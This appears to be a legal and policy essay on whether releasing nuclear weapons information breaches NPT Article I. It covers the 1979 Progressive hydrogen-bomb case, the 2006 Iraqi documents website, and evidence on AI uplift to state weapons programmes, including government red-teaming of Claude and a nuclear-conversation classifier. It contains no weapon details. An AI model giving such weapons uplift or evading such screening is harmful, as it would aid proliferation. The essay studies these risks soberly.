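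Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison and disciplines inmates. The International Law Commission calls this a narrow category. The law must authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, not merely permit it as part of general regulation, so a publisher or software company does not fall under Article 5 just because it holds a licence. But the official who grants the licence is a state organ, so granting it is an act of the state, and an accuser could ask whether that act was assistance.

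Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the person was in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, so a clear instruction to publish would suffice without continuing control. The instruction, direction or control must relate to the conduct that breaks the law. A government that pays a company to build a product has not necessarily told it to publish that product.

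State ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state. In one dispute, a state-owned Iranian oil company seized an American firm's property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because the claimant could not show that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state where the state had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result. This distinction matters in countries where the government owns or closely supervises technology firms.

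Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The occupation was at first a private act, though Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Then Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, to put pressure on Washington, and other Iranian authorities complied. The World Court held that these decisions turned the occupation into an act of the state. Approval alone usually does not count as adoption, so a minister who congratulates a company on a successful release has not adopted the release.

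### Helping another state, and knowing what the help is for

Article 16 of the Commission's rules, which covers aiding another state's wrongful act, fits the NPT badly, but its treatment of knowledge is still a useful guide to what "assist" means in the treaty.

The text of Article 16 requires the helping state to know the circumstances of the wrongful act but doesn't mention intent. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the relevant officials must have intended their help to facilitate the act, and that the help must have contributed significantly to it, though it need not have been essential. According to the commentary, a state giving aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. Lawyers can therefore cite Article 16 for a knowledge standard based on its text or a purpose standard based on the commentary.

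The World Court considered the question of knowledge again after the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. Bosnia's case against Serbia was the first that one country brought against another under the Genocide Convention (Morgan-Foster and Savoie 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). The judges found that the massacre was genocide, but that the evidence did not show that the killers had acted under Serbian direction or control (Dworkin 2007, *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide*).

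Bosnia also accused Serbia of complicity in genocide. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial military and financial support. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice compared complicity with Article 16 and held that an accomplice must at least know that the main perpetrator intends genocide. It did not decide whether the accomplice must share that intention. The complicity claim failed because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian leaders knew of the plan for genocide when they gave the support.

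Genocide is unusual in that its definition includes the perpetrator's intention to destroy a group, and Article I has no equivalent. But the judgment suggests that a court would not call a state an accomplice merely because its help proved useful to a wrongdoer. For a publication, what the government knew at the time of release would matter more than what someone later did with the information.

### A duty to prevent, and the power to influence

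The Court nevertheless held Serbia responsible on another ground. Members of the Genocide Convention promise to prevent genocide as well as not to commit it, and Serbia had failed to prevent it. For this breach, it was enough that Serbia's leaders knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide, even if they did not know that the killers had decided to commit it.

This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make reasonable efforts but need not succeed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, which varies with the strength of its links to them and its distance from the events. Serbia's close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence than other countries had, but its leaders could not show that they had used it. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* reports that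 the Court awarded no reparations because the evidence did not show that the genocide resulted from Serbia's failure to act.

A duty of due diligence is therefore easier to breach than the rule against complicity. A government that knew only of a serious risk and did nothing could be responsible without having helped anyone. If Article I contained such a duty, a private party's release of a model could put a government in breach even when the release was not the government's act.

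### Does Article I require governments to stop private help?

One argument for such a duty is that a state's failure to act can count as its conduct. The assistance clause forbids help "in any way", and a government that knowingly lets a firm send bomb designs to a foreign weapons programme arguably helps that programme by failing to stop the firm. The treaty would also achieve little if a government could let private suppliers provide the help it had promised not to provide itself.

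Supporters of a duty can also cite the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the World Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines that another state had laid in Albanian waters. Under the principle behind that ruling, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. But the principle protects only existing rights. A country outside the NPT has no treaty duty to refrain from making nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say whose rights it violates by making them.

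The wording of other treaties counts against reading this duty into Article I. Parties to the Genocide Convention expressly promise to prevent genocide. The 2017 ban treaty, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bans assistance and also contains a separate promise not to "allow" nuclear weapons on members' territory. Drafters can therefore ban toleration explicitly, but Article I contains no such ban.

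The superpowers' rejection of Egypt's 1967 amendment on private companies also counts against an implied duty. A defender of the duty could reply that the Americans called the amendment unnecessary, not undesirable, and that the bargain therefore assumed governments would keep control of weapons work. But a shared assumption is not a promise, and the Americans used this one to justify leaving the obligation out.

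The genocide judgment does not establish a duty under Article I to stop others from helping a state acquire nuclear weapons either. The judges limited what they said about prevention to the Genocide Convention. They also inferred a duty not to commit genocide from the duty to prevent it. Finding a duty of prevention in Article I would require the reverse inference, and a promise not to help does not imply a duty to stop others from helping.

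Article I therefore probably contains no general duty to police private publications. On a narrower and more plausible reading, a government assists if it knows that a particular transfer to a particular weapons programme is under way, can easily stop it, and decides to let it continue. Even this reading goes beyond anything the treaty's members have agreed. A government that neglects export controls on weapons-related technology may still breach other rules, such as Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have such controls, even if it does not breach the NPT.

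### Questions to ask about a publication

1. Who wrote and released it, and is there better evidence of this than press reports?
2. If a private person or company released it, did the state order or control the release, give the publisher public powers to exercise, or later adopt the release as its own?
3. Did officials take any decision of their own, such as funding, licensing or declassifying the material?
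4. Did it reach a non-nuclear-weapon state or people working for one, and did the publisher choose those recipients or release it to everyone?
5. Does it urge readers to make a weapon, or does it give practical help, and how much does that help add to what they already had?
6. What did officials know at the time about the contents and the likely users, and did they know of a particular weapons programme or only of a general risk?
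7. If the state merely failed to stop the release, which rule required it to act, and what could it have done?

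## Bomb information published by a magazine in 1979 and by a government in 2006

The CIA's manual encouraged abuses but taught no weapons science, which was at issue in two other American cases. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and in 2006 it shut down its own website after using it to post papers from Iraq's former bomb programme.

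### An article compiled from open sources

*The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, had a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few science courses at university, for an article on nuclear secrecy. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and questioning officials and scientists. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) gives a detailed account of what followed. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues were physicists at a government-funded laboratory who commented on a draft of the article and later gave evidence against the government, so they were hardly neutral, but they quote both sides' court papers at length.

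Morland wanted to show that the secret of the hydrogen bomb was no longer secret. He believed that officials used the appearance of secrecy to keep the public out of decisions about weapons, and that his article would be worth little unless it described the bomb correctly. In February 1979 the editors sent the finished article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. They wanted to cut about a fifth of the article. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

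The government's case was largely about proliferation. Thomas Pickering, an assistant secretary of state, swore that some countries might need a decade to develop a hydrogen bomb, and that the article could cut this to a few years. Two Energy Department officials, Duane Sewell and John Griffin, added that a shorter route to the weapon would "induce additional countries" to start a programme.

The defence's scientists thought the article would save a foreign designer very little time. Theodore Postol, one of the four physicists, said that anyone competent would reach Morland's ideas within hours of seeing a diagram in a general encyclopedia. Hugh DeWitt, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, said the article would save a few days. Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist, took a middle position, swearing that the article was far from enough to build a weapon but could shorten the work.

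Some of this testimony was weaker than it looked. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's published selection from the affidavits, includes one government witness's admission that he lacked the competence to assess what the article disclosed. It also notes that five of the physicists who had sworn that the basic ideas were widely known were not legally allowed to read the article.

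### Article I in the government's brief, and the judge's silence on it

DeVolpi and colleagues record that the government's lawyers quoted the assistance clause of Article I in a brief supporting their request to stop publication. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, also swore that disclosure would be contrary to American non-proliferation policy, including the policy adopted in the treaty.

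The clause binds the United States, not a magazine, and the lawyers do not seem to have explained how a private article could amount to American assistance. Quoting the clause made most sense if officials thought that allowing publication would be hard to reconcile with the country's promise. That view comes close to accepting a duty to restrain private suppliers, which American negotiators had refused to write into the treaty in 1967. The brief is weak evidence of what Article I means, because it was one government's argument in its own courts, in a suit that it later dropped.

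The government's concern for non-proliferation was also selective. Schlesinger and the heads of the two main weapons laboratories swore that publication would do grave harm. DeVolpi and colleagues, four physicists, point out that the same three men had recently opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. The physicists considered such a ban a far better way to stop hydrogen bombs from spreading.

Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), does not mention the treaty. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act and on a narrow exception to the constitutional rule against censoring publications in advance. The Supreme Court had once used the sailing dates of troopships as an example of what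 that exception covers. Warren considered proliferation only as a harm to the United States.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had missed what now seems an elementary point about chain reactions, and that nobody noticed for about a year. He thought that someone who learned the basic concepts might find the rest easy.

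The defendants called the information easy to obtain, but he also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first successful test. This was a weak argument, since few other countries had both the industry and the wish to build one. His main reason was that a court could later correct a wrong ruling against the magazine, while a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

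Warren named no country that was waiting for the article, but Pickering had given him secret intelligence about potential proliferators, so officials had particular countries in mind. That could matter if Article I is read to depend on what a government knew. India, for example, had tested a nuclear device in 1974 but had not built a hydrogen bomb, and the assistance clause covers help to a state that already has a simpler weapon.

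### How the case collapsed

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of scientists and media representatives, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had suggested. The government agreed but the magazine declined, as FAS later recalled with regret.

Then Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a secret 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The government had declassified it by mistake, and it had been open to the public for several years. Gerald Marsh, one of the four physicists, swore that the report went well beyond Morland's article and, unlike the article, could really help a country that already had a fission bomb.

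In June, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He held that a mistaken declassification had not put the report in the public domain, and that only Morland's article analysed all three of the bomb's key concepts accurately and in detail. The government's lawyers similarly argued that the article offered a "tutorial framework" connecting vague published descriptions with the precise but scattered facts in the report.

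The lawsuit also made the article more useful to a foreign weapons designer. The government conceded in a secret filing that by suing it had confirmed that Morland's description was essentially correct. Before the suit, a foreign reader would have had to rely on the claims of a freelance journalist.

A letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ended the case. As a hobby, Hansen had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information, and the first entry to be classified would win. He wrote to a senator describing his own design, without having seen Morland's description. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the next day the government dropped its suit, saying the information was no longer secret.

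The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H Bomb Case*. A year later, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. No higher court ever decided whether Warren had been right, and his reasoning does not bind other judges.

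### The Iraqi documents of 2006

In March 2006 the US government opened a website to publish papers from the 48,000 boxes its forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress and conservative publications had campaigned for the site. American search teams had not found evidence that Saddam Hussein had revived his weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, and the campaigners hoped that volunteers reading the papers would. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, resisted the idea, but President Bush approved the site after Republicans proposed a law to force the papers' release.

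William Broad reported this in the *New York Times* on 3 November 2006, in an article reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2006). An official from Negroponte's office had told Congress that reviewers set aside material that should stay classified but were to favour release. In April the acting head of the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors complained about a report on nerve agents, which soon disappeared from the site.

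The roughly one dozen nuclear documents were posted in September, some on the 12th and a longer report on the 20th. They described Iraq's secret bomb research before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had written some of them for UN inspectors.

*U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006) reports that scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about two weeks before the site closed, and that officials quickly removed two documents. In the last week of October, Olli Heinonen, the head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency, raised the matter with the American ambassador to the agency. The agency feared that the papers could help states such as Iran, which was then expanding its uranium enrichment in defiance of the Security Council. The government shut down the whole site on the evening of 2 November, after the *Times* had asked about the complaints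 and about seven weeks after the first nuclear documents had gone up.

Experts who saw the papers said they contained information that was not publicly available elsewhere. One of them was Ray Kidder, a senior Livermore physicist who had supported *The Progressive* in 1979. He had argued then that a foreign study group could easily find and combine the published material on the hydrogen bomb. But he thought parts of the Iraqi papers would help countries seeking the bomb and should have stayed secret. A senior American intelligence official called the papers a road map that works "only if you already have a car". He thought they could help a serious state programme such as Iran's, but probably not terrorists.

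The government could not easily claim ignorance. According to European diplomats, some of the documents were identical to papers that the Security Council had received in late 2002, except that the Council's copies had been heavily edited. The United States and other nuclear-weapon states had been consulted about the deletions. However, FAS pointed out in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* that reviewers had cleared the documents before release and that detailed weapon blueprints were already public.

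Broad mentions no government that accused the United States of breaching Article I. The complaints he describes came from inspectors, weapons scientists and unnamed diplomats, who objected to the danger and did not mention the treaty. That omission is weak evidence that they thought the posting was lawful, because a private protest was a quicker way to get the documents removed.

### Which publication comes closer to a breach

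Article I fits the Iraqi website much better than the magazine, because the US government published the website. Morland and his editors were private citizens whom the government tried to stop, so the rules on attribution don't make their article an American act. The American negotiators had relied on US nuclear law when they rejected Egypt's amendment on private companies. In 1979 the government used that law against a journalist with no access to classified papers, but Hansen's letter was still published.

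The 1956 report is a better candidate for a breach than the article. A government agency had declassified it by mistake, but that was still an official act. If Marsh was right, the report was also more useful to a bomb designer. On the broadest reading of "assist", leaving it on open shelves could have been a breach if a non-nuclear-weapon state used it. It was not a breach if assisting requires knowledge, because nobody had noticed the error.

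Publishing the Iraqi documents online was plainly the state's own act, so only the meaning of "assist" is in doubt. The government's purpose was to find evidence against Saddam Hussein, and it did not direct the documents to any foreign programme. If "assist" requires a purpose of helping another state get the bomb, there was no breach.

The answer is less certain if the test is what officials knew. The edited papers of 2002 were a warning, and from October officials also had a complaint from their own scientists. But they seem to have known only of a general risk that some country would use the papers, not that a particular laboratory was using them. They also removed documents when challenged. On balance, the posting looks more like serious carelessness than a breach of Article I, although leaving the site up after Heinonen's warning about Iran would have been much harder to defend.

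Neither publication could be recalled. The 1979 dispute was over an injunction because a court can do little once copies are in circulation. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who testified for the government, thought scientists abroad were likely to notice an article in a serious magazine that had covered atomic energy before. The Iraqi site had a following of bloggers, translators and amateur historians, and anyone with an internet connection could download its contents. Shutting it down stopped new readers but could not retrieve copies already made.

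### Is a compilation of public facts dangerous?

Bethe and Kidder argued about this by letter during the 1979 case. Kidder said a foreign study group was certain to find the relevant published articles and to work out the secret once it had them side by side. Bethe replied that they disagreed over whether to consider the articles "independently, or collected together". He thought turning the published material into Morland's description took a great deal of analysis and creativity.

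The magazine's lawyers relied on an earlier espionage case in which the federal judge Learned Hand had ruled that condensing and rearranging public information gives a foreign government no "advantage" under the Espionage Act. This rule is useful in criminal trials because it tells people in advance what they may publish, but it is doubtful as a description of research, since people pay for textbooks and literature reviews because someone has already sorted the material. How much work a compilation saves depends on who reads it. A country with experienced weapons designers can do its own search, while a country without them would save more work but is less likely to have the industry to use the result.

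*Open-Source Nukes* (2025), by Muth, a lecturer at the University of Chicago, goes much further than Morland's defenders. Muth argues that the world should stop trying to keep basic weapon designs secret and concentrate on controlling the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, because knowledge spreads further every year while the materials remain scarce and hard to make. He also thinks secrecy does harm by pushing countries into hidden laboratories and dangerous experiments near populated areas. He would therefore publish tested designs for relatively low-yield fission weapons. He compares this to Volvo letting other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free, which spared them from inventing worse ones.

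Muth is right that a design is useless without material, and the experts in both American cases said much the same about industry. But his seat-belt comparison suggests that publishing bomb designs would be assistance. Volvo's design was valuable because it saved other firms the engineering, and Muth expects published bomb designs to do the same for governments. If the designs would spare a country years of experiments, they would help it build a weapon sooner. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states that set up such an archive would be deliberately giving practical help, which is much closer to "assist" than publication by the magazine or on the Iraqi site. Muth's argument is better as a case for changing the rules than as a reading of Article I.

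DeVolpi and colleagues proposed a more useful distinction. They wanted scientists to be free to discuss anything a competent person could deduce from public knowledge, but wanted weapons-test data kept secret because no country can get it without an expensive and visible testing programme. That distinction would explain why Kidder defended the article but objected to the Iraqi papers, which recorded another country's experiments and failures.

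Zhang and Henderson apply Warren's reasoning to AI models. They think a model that combines public facts into a weapon design could well make its developer liable under the Atomic Energy Act, even if the model never learned a classified fact. They note that Warren seemed to infer from the harmfulness of the information that the publishers had "reason to believe" it would cause harm. That approach would leave a developer little room to plead good intentions. But they doubt that restricting information will work if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

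Morland spent six months collecting and sorting his material into a single article, which the government could read before it sued. A model could do the sorting again for each user, with a different result each time. Researchers could then test Bethe's question about articles "collected together" by measuring how much further people get with a model than with a library and a search engine.

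## What AI models have been shown to add to a nuclear weapons effort

AI researchers use "uplift" to mean how much further someone gets with a model than with the other sources available. Public debate is mostly about uplift to amateurs and terrorists. For Article I, the relevant user is a government with physicists, engineers, money and perhaps a reactor, because the assistance clause covers help to states. Such a government might save a year even if it learned far less from a model than an amateur, who could learn an enormous amount and still have no way to make a bomb.

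Nobody can run a controlled trial on a weapons programme, so the evidence consists of secret tests by American officials, published tests in other sciences, and expert opinion.

### Material, industry and secrecy

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A government must either enrich natural uranium or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. Both routes take large plants, many skilled workers and usually years. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for a US defence agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) consider obtaining this material the fundamental obstacle, and AI cannot produce it. The experts they surveyed thought AI could help engineers run enrichment plants better and trace faults, but that scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit the gains.

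A programme also depends on precise manufacturing, tightly controlled equipment and people who have done similar work. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and could not fully write it down. A model can explain a procedure and suggest why an attempt failed, but someone still has to do the work and notice when the explanation is wrong.

Knowledge could also make secret nuclear work easier to hide if a government needed fewer foreign specialists and made fewer failed purchases. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that plants for making fissile material tend to be large or to release detectable traces, whereas the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. Since 1991 outsiders have uncovered secret nuclear work in Iraq, Iran, Syria and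 North Korea.

Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that already know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. According to Briefly's summary of *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the journalist Matthew Gault observed that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot.

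These cases support the view, shared by Muth, that the world should worry about materials, not knowledge. The argument is strongest against fears about amateurs, who have no fissile material. It is weaker for North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel, which the treaty counts as non-nuclear-weapon states. They already have fissile material, so knowledge makes up more of what they still lack. The argument is also weaker for a country that has enrichment plants but no experienced weapons designers.

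### The American tests of Claude

In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. That October, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported Anthropic's work with the NNSA in November.

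NNSA staff spent a year "red-teaming" Claude, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of it, in a secure environment on a version of Amazon's cloud service for top-secret material. Anthropic and the agency then turned to screening, and in August 2025 they announced a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Sorting them is difficult because, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) put it, a legitimate nuclear researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may ask similar questions.

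Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier without showing each other their confidential information. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so it wrote artificial ones based on examples from NNSA and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

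In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so probably about 80 were harmless. Raising no false alarms on 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. Anthropic describes worrying nuclear conversations as rare, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more mistaken flags than correct ones.

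Anthropic also applied the classifier to a share of Claude's real traffic, and during a crisis in the Middle East it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

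These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a kind of question. Uplift depends on how good Claude's answers were, which the figures do not measure. In Gault's article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called the company's promise "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

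Khlaaf is right that a good filter is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Her other claim, that a model without secrets needs no filter, is too strong. Phillips worked from public sources in 1976 and the government still classified the result, and OpenAI found a milder version of the same problem in GPT-4. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) quotes OpenAI's 2023 conclusion that a key risk of the model was its ability to produce public but "difficult-to-find information", which saved users time on research. That supports Bethe in his argument with Kidder. However, saving time on a literature search helps a government much less if it can assign twenty people to the search.

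The classifier also protects only Anthropic's own service. It does nothing about open-weight models, which are the main worry for Pan and Cheng.

### What the 2026 safety reports include

AI developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) runs to more than 200 pages. Its weapons tests cover chemical and biological weapons, but it has no section on nuclear weapons.

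When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later explained that it had focused its tests on biological weapons at first because it judged that the consequences could be so severe. In its first general risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks.

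Publicly reported government testing follows the same pattern. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, tested Claude Opus 4.6 for a week with other government partners. Anthropic says the purpose was to find out whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and usable ideas in a national security context.

The biological results are still the best published guide to what a model adds for people who are already competent. The threshold in the September card that comes close to the question that matters for Article I is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards for vetted users, does not meet this threshold. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search)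 to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Another exercise gives more support to the idea that AI can replace specialists. Biologists with doctorates worked with experts on language models to plan a defence of crops against a fictional engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the judges could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

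The result comes from only five teams, and nobody had to carry out the plans. Anthropic's testers also found that the model could be wrong by a factor of ten or more and too optimistic about practical obstacles. People who knew the subject tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. If the same is true of nuclear work, a government's scientists would get more out of a model than an amateur, because they could tell which answers to discard. It is uncertain how well findings from biology apply to nuclear engineering, because biology has a large commercial industry and plentiful public data, and nuclear weapons have neither.

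### Scientific reasoning in newer models

Allison and Herzog wrote in 2025 that the newest models were showing scientific and engineering skills once thought to be unique to human experts. The expertise was often narrow, and the models could be less reliable than human researchers. Allison and Herzog cite research in which models produced new proofs, reaction mechanisms and shortcuts for algorithms, and think that some sceptics' view that a model trained on existing science cannot go beyond it is losing ground. Anthropic's September card reports further gains in novel mathematical and scientific reasoning.

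Bajema and Zarka also objected that public models often give plausible but false answers, and that it takes expertise to sort these from the correct ones. Allison and Herzog accept that even the best models need human review on complex, high-stakes tasks. A government with its own physicists can do that review, so it could use a model for a good deal of routine analysis.

A weapons programme has to decide which questions to ask, and many of the answers depend on measurements that governments keep secret or on experiments the programme has yet to carry out. DeVolpi and colleagues argued, with weapons-test data in mind, that some knowledge cannot be worked out from public science. Better reasoning by an AI model does not supply such data.

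Developers willingly publish results on general physics. The September card lists a physics benchmark called CritPT under the model's general capabilities, separately from the pages on weapons.

### Replacing experts and hiding a programme

Allison and Herzog, two political scientists, make the fullest case that AI could matter to a government seeking the bomb. They argue that general-purpose models may soon replace some of the skilled staff who design weapons and conceal the work. Companies have strong reasons to make models good at mathematics, coding and science, which also gives the models skills relevant to weapons, even though there is no commercial reason to build a system for designing bombs. Combined with 3D printing and computer simulation, such models could shrink the workforce and buildings that make a secret programme detectable.

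AI also helps people detect nuclear weapons programmes. It can search satellite images for heat from undeclared plants, pick suspicious purchases out of trade records, and help distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. Pan and Cheng add that NNSA has used AI for years to track nuclear activity in rival countries, and that inspectors could use it to review surveillance footage from nuclear sites. Allison and Herzog worry about pace, because commercial AI improves continuously while governments have tended to upgrade detection in bursts after a failure, as they did after discovering in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden.

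They turn this race into a mathematical model. The means of hiding a programme have an index, P, which starts at 20, and the means of finding one have an index, D, which starts at 50. P follows an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g is the speed of growth. The ceiling of 120 represents the limits that materials and physics impose however good the software becomes. D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is then:

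0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The chance of detection is close to 100 per cent when D is far ahead of P, slightly above 50 per cent when the two are equal, and never below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume that governments start one secret programme every 20 years. They calculate the cumulative chance of missing one over a decade if the technology for hiding doubles every 36, 25 or 7 months. They repeat the calculation with three large, early improvements in detection, and again assuming that more governments will try once hiding becomes easy.

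| Doubling time of hiding technology | Usual detection upgrades | Large early upgrades | Usual upgrades, more governments tempted | Large early upgrades, more governments tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected within ten years. The rows in the second column differ mostly because P overtakes D at different times, in about year 6 at the slowest speed, year 4 at the middle speed and year 1 at the fastest. Soon after that, each new attempt has close to a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. Better detection helps a great deal at the slower speeds because it delays or prevents P from overtaking D. At the fastest speed, it delays this by only a few months.

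Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of organising the argument, not as a forecast. That is the right way to read it, because the results follow from indices that they chose and nobody has measured. The seven-month figure comes from how fast some general AI abilities have improved, and applying it to hiding an enrichment plant is a large extrapolation. P also includes 3D printing and other tools, so the percentages do not isolate what a language model adds. An undetected programme might still fail to produce a bomb.

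### Who would gain most

Montgomery, a sceptic whom Allison and Herzog discuss, suggests that governments may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Earlier equipment was complex and needed tacit knowledge, and weak institutions used it badly. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because so many people already use it. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

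The comparison is limited because the racers already knew how to fly drones, and using a chatbot at work doesn't teach people nuclear engineering. Bajema and Zarka also found reasons to agree with Montgomery. People who can build specialised AI systems and people who understand nuclear engineering are rarely on the same team, and bureaucracies are slow to bring them together. But an engineer can ask a general-purpose model questions without such a team, which was not true of most earlier technology.

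Bajema and Zarka spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and its allies. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up the work of people who already have expertise and resources. Interviewees often said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't use the answers.

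The nuclear findings differ by type of country. Established nuclear powers would gain little because they have already refined their designs. Less experienced states could use AI to search the scientific literature, improve production and find weak points in supply chains, though a lack of secret design data would hold them back. The most likely beneficiary is therefore a state between the two, with trained scientists and a budget but little weapons experience. Article I was written mainly to stop states of this kind from acquiring nuclear weapons.

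Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, has found Claude useful for its staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025) reports that about 3,200 scientists and operational staff saw it at work at an event that March. This is a company's announcement about a customer, and Livermore does a great deal of research unrelated to weapons. The announcement is reasonable evidence that trained scientists value the tool, but not that it helps anyone design a bomb.

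Expert opinion had changed little before the latest models. In *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024), Williams wrote that new technology might open routes to nuclear weapons but had not yet done so. In September 2025, Bajema and Zarka still saw gradual rather than revolutionary change. They added that AI's role could expand dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology or took over hands-on work through robots.

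On the public evidence, a current model would probably save a competent government time on analysis, literature searches and planning. Nobody has shown publicly that a model would remove the need for fissile material, or that any government has used one to get closer to a bomb.

### Why outsiders cannot check the results

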